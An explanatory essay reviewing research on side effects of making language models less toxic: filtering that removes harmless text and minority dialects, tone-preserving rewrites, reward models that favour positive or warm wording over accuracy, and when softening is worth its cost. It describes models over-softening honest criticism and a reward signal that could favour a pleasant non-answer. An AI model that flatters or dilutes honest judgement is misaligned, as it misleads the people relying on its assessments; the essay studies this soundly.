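In an early test of these side effects, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, trained a language model on C4, a large collection of web pages. They then trained other versions after removing every document with a Perspective score above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05, which left 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents. The strictest cut-off is low enough to remove inoffensive text. The sentence "I am a person" scored 0.08 in the disability study described earlier, though whole web pages may score differently.

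The filters reduced toxicity as measured by Perspective's own scores. The researchers gave each model the openings of toxic texts and generated 25 continuations of each opening. At least one continuation scored above 0.5 for 87% of the openings with the unfiltered model, compared with 41% with the most strictly filtered one.

Human raters also found the filtered models less toxic, but they often disagreed with the remaining high scores. After the strongest interventions, most of the continuations that Perspective scored as likely to be toxic were false positives. Among the high-scoring continuations from the most strictly filtered model, 30.2% contained the word "gay".

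The filtered models also became worse at predicting text, as measured by "loss" (lower is better). With the strictest filter, loss rose by 7% on documents that Perspective scored below 0.1 and by 34% on those it scored at 0.5 or above. The higher-scoring documents include abuse that developers don't want a model to learn. They probably also include harmless swearing and other strong language, but Welbl and colleagues didn't separate these from the abuse.

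Loss rose more after detoxification for text about female actors than male ones, and more for tweets in African American English than for those in white-aligned English. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) also found that detoxification steered models away from African American English and mentions of minorities. Newer methods have problems with dialect too. In *Rejected Dialects* (2025), all 17 reward models predicted people's preferences less accurately for texts in African American English, and the difference was statistically significant for 12 of them.

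None of these results shows whether a detoxified model can still criticise, grieve or express anger. Average loss might not reveal such a change, as a result about filtering finished replies makes clear. If a filter accepts at least a share *ε* of a model's drafts, it can raise the loss per token (a word or part of a word) by at most

−(ln *ε*)/*n*

for a text of *n* tokens. With a quarter of drafts accepted and a text of 100 tokens, the limit is (ln 4)/100 ≈ 0.014, compared with a loss of about 2.4 for the unfiltered model. A filter could reject every expression of grief and barely change the average, as long as it accepted enough other drafts.

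### Removing the abuse and keeping the anger

*Chinese Toxic Language Mitigation via Sentiment Polarity Consistent Rewrites* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can remove toxicity from a text without changing its sentiment. It introduces ToxiRewriteCN, a dataset of 1,556 toxic Chinese texts, each with a non-toxic rewrite that preserves the sentiment and a list of the toxic words in the original. In the paper's opening example, a customer complains rudely about a slow delivery. A keyword filter blocks the message, while an overly polite rewrite hides the customer's anger and misleads the support agent.

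The researchers took their material from six existing datasets. They removed hate speech and attacks on groups, then used Qwen-Max, a commercial language model, to keep only texts that it confidently identified as toxic. After further checks, 5,132 texts remained. Qwen-Max drafted a rewrite of each, with instructions to replace only the toxic parts and preserve the emotional tone. Three native speakers then reviewed the drafts:

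| Decision | Texts |
|---|---|
| Accept the rewrite unchanged | 482 |
| Correct the rewrite by hand | 1,085 |
| Discard the original as not toxic | 709 |
| Discard the original as too toxic | 2,856 |

A final round of checks removed 11 of the 1,567 finished rewrites. Annotators rejected about one in seven candidates as non-toxic, even though these texts had passed the earlier checks. Many other texts were discarded as too toxic, so the dataset represents milder abuse, where feeling and insult are easier to separate.

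The most common word on the toxic lists is the Chinese word for "disgusting", with 230 occurrences. Wang and colleagues observe that it usually expresses strong dissatisfaction and often involves no personal attack. If a rewrite keeps "disgusting" where it is listed as toxic, it fails their word test, even if the writer is describing a meal. The labels therefore count some negative judgement as toxic, although the dataset is meant to preserve negative sentiment.

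The researchers trained two classifiers to test 17 language models. One labels a rewrite toxic or non-toxic. The other, which they call a sentiment classifier, labels it toxic, neutral or polite. The desired label is "neutral", which means the rewrite keeps the original feeling without the abuse. "Polite" means the model softened the text too much. The table gives the results for five models.

| Model | Rewrites with no listed toxic word | Toxic | Neutral | Polite |
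|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.2% | 18.3% | 67.2% | 14.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.0% | 20.9% | 57.8% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.9% | 30.6% | 62.0% | 7.5% |
| OpenAI o1 | 93.2% | 38.5% | 56.8% | 4.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 82.0% | 35.0% | 43.4% | 21.5% |

Of the 17 models, OpenAI's o1 had the lowest share of polite rewrites and Llama 3 8B had the highest. Excessive politeness was usually the less common failure, as every model except DeepSeek-R1 produced more rewrites labelled toxic than polite. Its frequency also depended on the setting. Llama 3 8B made 12% of single sentences too polite, but 35% of texts from short dialogues.

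Some of the rewrites flagged as toxic may have been angry but not toxic. The toxicity classifier flagged 19.2% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's rewrites, but only 2.1% of the rewrites still contained a listed toxic word, so at least 17% were flagged without containing one. Wang and colleagues suggest that such models preserve emotional intensity, which the classifier wrongly flags as toxic. That is plausible, but a rewrite can also insult someone without using a listed word, and the published rates don't distinguish the two cases.

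The angry test comment could be rewritten as "The clinic cancelled on me again and I am absolutely furious", which removes the swearing but keeps the anger, or as "I would appreciate help with rescheduling my appointment", which removes both. If developers rewarded rewrites only for low toxicity scores, and the classifier gave more intense comments higher scores, the second version could earn the higher reward.

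The sentiment classifier can't show conclusively how much feeling each rewrite preserved, because it puts toxicity and politeness on one scale and can't record negativity separately from abuse. The researchers also trained it only on data from ToxiRewriteCN, the dataset they used to test the models.

In a separate comparison, people chose the tone-preserving rewrite over the polite one in 79 of 100 pairs when asked which better preserved the user's intent while removing toxicity. This result doesn't show which message people would rather receive.

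### Whether reward models prefer positive wording

ToxiRewriteCN tests finished language models, so it can't show why they soften a text. One possible cause is the reward model, which can learn from people's choices to favour pleasant wording, even if developers never use a toxicity classifier. *SteerRM* (2026) cites earlier research in which politeness, length and formatting influenced reward models.

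In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Positive words scored higher, as they should for that question. One model gave high scores to "love" and "hope", and put "ransomware" and "pathologist" near the bottom with racist slurs.

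When the researchers asked for the worst thing ever, negative words scored higher. The scores these reward models give negative words therefore depend partly on the question.

The same study found weaker signs of a preference for positive answers. In a search for high-scoring multi-token answers, the best answers to the "worst thing" question generally scored lower than the best answers to the positive questions. Answers that stressed the question's subjectivity scored especially well. Christian and colleagues suggest that this might reflect "a general avoidance of negative sentiments", but "that depends" is also a reasonable answer to such a question.

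Lists of tokens can't show how a reward model scores a bad review. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) came closer in *RATE* by comparing positive and negative versions of whole answers. They asked GPT-4o to reverse an answer's sentiment and change nothing else, but it also corrected typos and changed other features. Comparing the rewrite with the original would therefore mix the effect of sentiment with the effects of those other changes. To avoid this, they had GPT-4o reverse the sentiment a second time and compared the two rewrites.

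For an answer *y* that was originally negative, the difference in reward is

*δ* = *R*(*y*⁺) − *R*(*y*⁺⁻),

where *y*⁺ is the positive rewrite and *y*⁺⁻ is that rewrite made negative again. For an originally positive answer, it is *R*(*y*⁻⁺) − *R*(*y*⁻). The average of *δ* estimates the effect of sentiment, provided that unintended changes are equally likely in both directions and affect the reward independently of sentiment.

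In the ten examples that Reber and colleagues published from a set of assistant answers, the reward model gave the positive rewrite a higher score in eight, the same score in one and a lower score in one. These are only illustrations, and many of the pairs differ in more than tone:

| Positive rewrite | Negative rewrite | Reward, positive | Reward, negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| "great" to try relaxation techniques | "frustrating" to try them | 0.100 | 0.092 |
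| a fish soup is "wonderful" | the soup is "disappointing" | 0.102 | 0.051 |
| what a degree prepares the student for | what a degree is "unable" to do | 0.109 | 0.039 |

The first pair comes closest to differing only in tone, and its scores are similar. The second reverses the opinion of the soup, and the third changes the facts about the degree. A reward model should give a false answer a lower score, so the third pair, which has the largest gap, is the least informative about negative sentiment.

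A fair test would compare a blunt answer with a gentle one that reaches the same negative verdict for the same reasons. To test the role of annotation guidelines, researchers would also have two groups of raters label the same answers, one using a definition of toxicity that excludes honest criticism and the other using a definition without that exclusion. They would then train two otherwise identical reward models, one on each set of labels, and compare how they score fair but harsh answers.

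None of these studies isolates the annotation definition as the cause of a preference for positive wording. Researchers have measured false alarms in toxicity scores, over-polite rewrites, and how reward models respond to sentiment. The claim that a broad definition of toxicity causes these effects is an inference.

Research on other biases shows that this question can be answered. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traces reward models' preferences for features such as length and jargon to their training data. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model trained to predict which replies from Meta's AI assistant would receive a "love" reaction. The model favoured warm, empathetic replies and friendly farewells, but was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual answers. It learned from approval rather than toxicity labels, but it shows how a signal about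 tone can reward pleasantness without rewarding accuracy.

### Anger and sadness on request

*From Rational Answers to Emotional Resonance* (2025) claims that training models to follow human values has suppressed their ability to express emotions. If so, the models should struggle to write angry or sad text even when someone asks for it.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, found little sign of this in a small Llama model that had been through such training. They gave it descriptions of everyday events and told it to respond with anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise or disgust. It expressed the requested emotion about 99% of the time, according to another language model whose judgements the researchers checked by hand.

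The results for a Qwen model were less clear. It usually expressed negative emotions when told to, but rarely did when the researchers tried to induce them by changing its internal activations. The researchers suggest safety training as the reason but didn't test this.

*Gemma Needs Help* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma models can express distress, mostly through self-deprecation, without being told to. The researchers didn't have access to details of Gemma's later training, so they couldn't identify what amplified the distress.

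These findings are evidence against a general loss of negative emotion. They don't show whether a model will tell a novelist that a plot fails, because a model can follow an instruction to sound angry without judging anyone's work. A model may be able to write harsh criticism but still avoid it in ordinary answers because training rewarded gentler ones more.

### When a cautious threshold is reasonable

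Developers can accept some softened answers as the price of preventing abuse. Suppose *p* is the probability that a reply is abusive, *C*ₘ is the cost of letting abuse through and *C*ₛ is the cost of softening a harmless reply. Softening is the cheaper choice on average if

*p* > *C*ₛ/(*C*ₛ + *C*ₘ).

If an abusive reply is nine times as harmful as an unnecessary softening, the model should soften a reply once the probability that it is abusive reaches 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. Nine in ten replies at that threshold would have been harmless without softening. Softening them is still reasonable, because a user who gets a vague answer can ask for a blunter one, but an apology doesn't undo a cruel reply to someone in distress.

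Welbl and colleagues don't consider it safe for a language model to use slurs that members of a minority can safely reclaim among themselves, because a model has no identity. They acknowledge that this approach would be wrong for some applications. Ignoring negative language altogether would not be a solution because, as Christian and colleagues note, a reward model must be sensitive to differences among negative texts to steer a language model away from harmful ones.

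But the calculation works only if *p* is the probability of abuse. If the score also rises with negative tone, an honest negative review of a novel can cross the threshold without being any more likely to harm the writer. The harm from a vague reply also depends on the use. It may be small in casual conversation, but a writer who pays for an assessment of a manuscript doesn't get one.
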